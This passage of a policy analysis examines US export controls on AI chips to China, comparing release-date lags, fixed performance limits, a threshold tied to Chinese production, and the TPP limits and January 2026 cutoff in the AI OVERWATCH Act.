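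Allowing the Y1 could be the most serious security error in the table. If a buyer removed the software limit from 10,000 of these chips, their combined TPP would rise from about 158 million to 600 million. In 2021, Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a similar software limit that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on some machines. Permanently disabling part of the chip is much safer, but a laboratory that measures only the chip's speed on arrival could not tell which method the maker had used.

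The date rules can also lead to serious security errors, but none of these four products is an example. A B200 made and sold in 2025 would pass both date tests, although it is more than twice as fast as the H200. A rule that exempts old chips is safe only if the government is willing to export the fastest chip that existed on the cutoff date.

### What a fixed lag means in performance

A rolling release-date rule holds buyers back by a fixed number of years, but what that means in performance depends on how fast chips improve. If performance doubles every D years, a lag of L years leaves a gap of:

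gap = 2^(L/D)

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips on 16-bit numbers was growing by about 43 percent a year, doubling every 1.9 years. At that rate, with a three-year lag, the newest chip would be about three times as fast as the best one allowed (2^(3/1.9) ≈ 3).

| Lag | Doubling every year | Doubling every 1.9 years | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
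| 1 year | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 4.0 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 years | 8.0 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |

A fixed lag holds the buyer further back when progress speeds up and less far back when it slows. To keep a threefold performance gap, the government would need a lag of 1.6 years if performance doubled every year, but 4.8 years if it doubled every three years. It would have to keep measuring performance to set the lag, so the rule would be less simple than it looks.

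Under a fixed performance limit, by contrast, the gap between the limit and the leading chips grows every year. The B200's TPP of 36,000 is about 1.7 times the limit of 21,000. If leading chips improved from there at Epoch AI's rate, their TPP would be about five times the limit after three years.

The formula also treats progress as continuous, although companies release chips in steps. A three-year rule would have lifted controls on the H100 in October 2025, when the B200 was 2.3 times as fast. It would lift them on the H200 during 2027 and on the B200 around the end of that year, and the performance gap would depend on what Nvidia was selling by then.

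These figures are for single chips. A buyer can make up a threefold gap by buying three times as many old chips, though these will need more electricity, space and networking. A lag must therefore be paired with a limit on quantity if the aim is to hold back a country's total computing power.

### A threshold that follows Chinese production

In an August 2025 letter, Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for chip sales to China (House Select Committee on China, 2025). American companies could sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best one it produces domestically at commercial scale. Each year, BIS would use an intelligence assessment of Chinese production to set limits on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth.

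Moolenaar wanted Chinese companies to keep depending on American hardware, which gives the United States a reason to sell them chips. But chips much better than China's own would help Chinese developers compete with American AI companies and cloud providers. In the letter, he rejected limits tied to American products, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip. Those limits rise as American chips improve, even if Chinese factories make no progress.

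The proposal would also cap China's total computing power, including that of chips it makes itself, at 10 percent of the American total, to prevent what the letter calls "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". If the American total were 100 units and China already had 8, BIS could license only 2 more. Officials would also have to estimate the number of smuggled chips, or China's true total could exceed the cap.

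An exporter could easily follow this rule by comparing a chip's datasheet with four published numbers. The government would have the harder job of deciding what China can make. Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could manufacture at most 200,000 Ascend chips domestically in 2025. Yet Townhall's opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) puts Huawei's shipments at more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. Stockpiled foreign dies or a projection that was too low could explain much of the difference.

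The threshold would depend heavily on which chips officials decide China can make at scale. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's 910C at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of 12,480. But *Moolenaar* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes the chairman as saying that Huawei's flagship appears to have been made in Taiwan and South Korea. If officials decided that China could make only single-die chips of this type at scale, the benchmark would fall to 6,240. With a margin of 10 percent (the letter gives no figure), the limit would be about 13,700 based on the 910C and 6,900 based on a single-die chip. The H200 would exceed both limits.

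Chinese companies would also have reasons to influence the assessment. Huawei could keep stronger Nvidia chips out of its home market by hiding how much it can make, while Chinese AI developers would benefit if American officials overestimated Huawei. A new chip takes years to develop, so chip designers would have trouble planning for a limit that could change every year.

### A generation behind, or fixed in law

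The Trump administration's policy has been closer to selling China Nvidia's previous generation, the H200, while holding back its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reasoning in July 2025, when the policy concerned the H20. He said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

The Townhall article, by a former congressman, supports this view with a precedent from satellites. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. The article warns that tight chip controls are helping Huawei in the same way, and says the company shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026.

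The satellite case is good evidence that customers can design American parts out of a product. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because American controls were only one of the things keeping Nvidia out of China. As of May 2026, for example, none of the chips that BIS had approved for Chinese buyers under the H200 policy had shipped.

A generation is also an uneven measure. The H100 had 3.2 times the TPP of the A100, while the B200 had 2.3 times that of the H100. Companies decide what to call a generation, so a manufacturer could get an older chip released from controls sooner by giving a small upgrade a new generation name.

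Supporters of fixed limits want the gap to grow, and several bills have proposed such limits. The GAIN AI Act, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), stated that the Commerce Department should refuse licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*, another bill would have barred Nvidia and AMD for 30 months from supplying China with chips better than Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that selling China advanced chips does even more damage in the long run than in the short run.

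Putting the limits in a law also makes them harder to relax. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Warren and Senator Jim Banks want Congress to have more oversight of major export decisions, which the Commerce Department can now make alone. But a mistaken limit could last a long time. Congress did not let the president move satellites back to the ordinary export rules until a law signed in January 2013, more than 14 years after the original restriction.

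### The release date in the AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks's current bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), combines performance limits with a cutoff date. As introduced in April, it would require BIS to refuse every licence to send a "restricted" data-centre chip to China and several other countries. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, or 4,800 or more if it was "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026". Lower limits apply to chips that are fast for their size.

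This two-part test handles most of the earlier examples well. The H200 is not automatically refused, because Nvidia was already selling it before 2026, but it still needs a licence. The ban does not cover the weak chip with a TPP of 1,500, even though it launched later. The Y1 is refused because it is a new design, even though it matches the H200. A company could therefore no longer qualify a new chip for sale to China by designing it to fall just below a TPP of 21,000.

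A new version of the H20 would still avoid the ban because its TPP and density would be below the limits for new chips, and the definition of a restricted chip does not include memory bandwidth. A separate part of the bill does cover memory bandwidth, so the chip would need a licence, but BIS could choose to grant it.

The date would be fairly easy to check. It had already passed when Banks introduced the bill, so no company could rush out an announcement to beat it, and advertisements and price lists leave a public record. The wording is less clear about the renamed H100, and about whether the date applies to a design or to each chip. Read literally, "an integrated circuit" first marketed after January 1 could mean an individual H200 made that March. The sponsors probably meant the design, since *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes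 the bill as codifying the January 2026 rule, under which newly made H200s can qualify.

The bill would nevertheless be stricter than that rule. It would put the cutoff date in the binding text, so BIS would have to refuse a chip launched in June 2026 with a TPP of 18,000. The April version would also cancel existing licences and block new ones, even for the H200, until shortly after the government sent Congress a national AI strategy. BIS could not change the performance limits until two years after that.

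Mast's June amendment to the House defence bill uses the same date and limits. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that lawmakers had circulated a version with a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Eastland described on December 4 a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips. By then the bill, like the Chip Security Act, was due to go into the final defence package, but negotiators had not released the text. Neither account mentions the January 1 date. If that date is still in the text when Congress votes, the United States will be close to having its first binding release date for AI chips.
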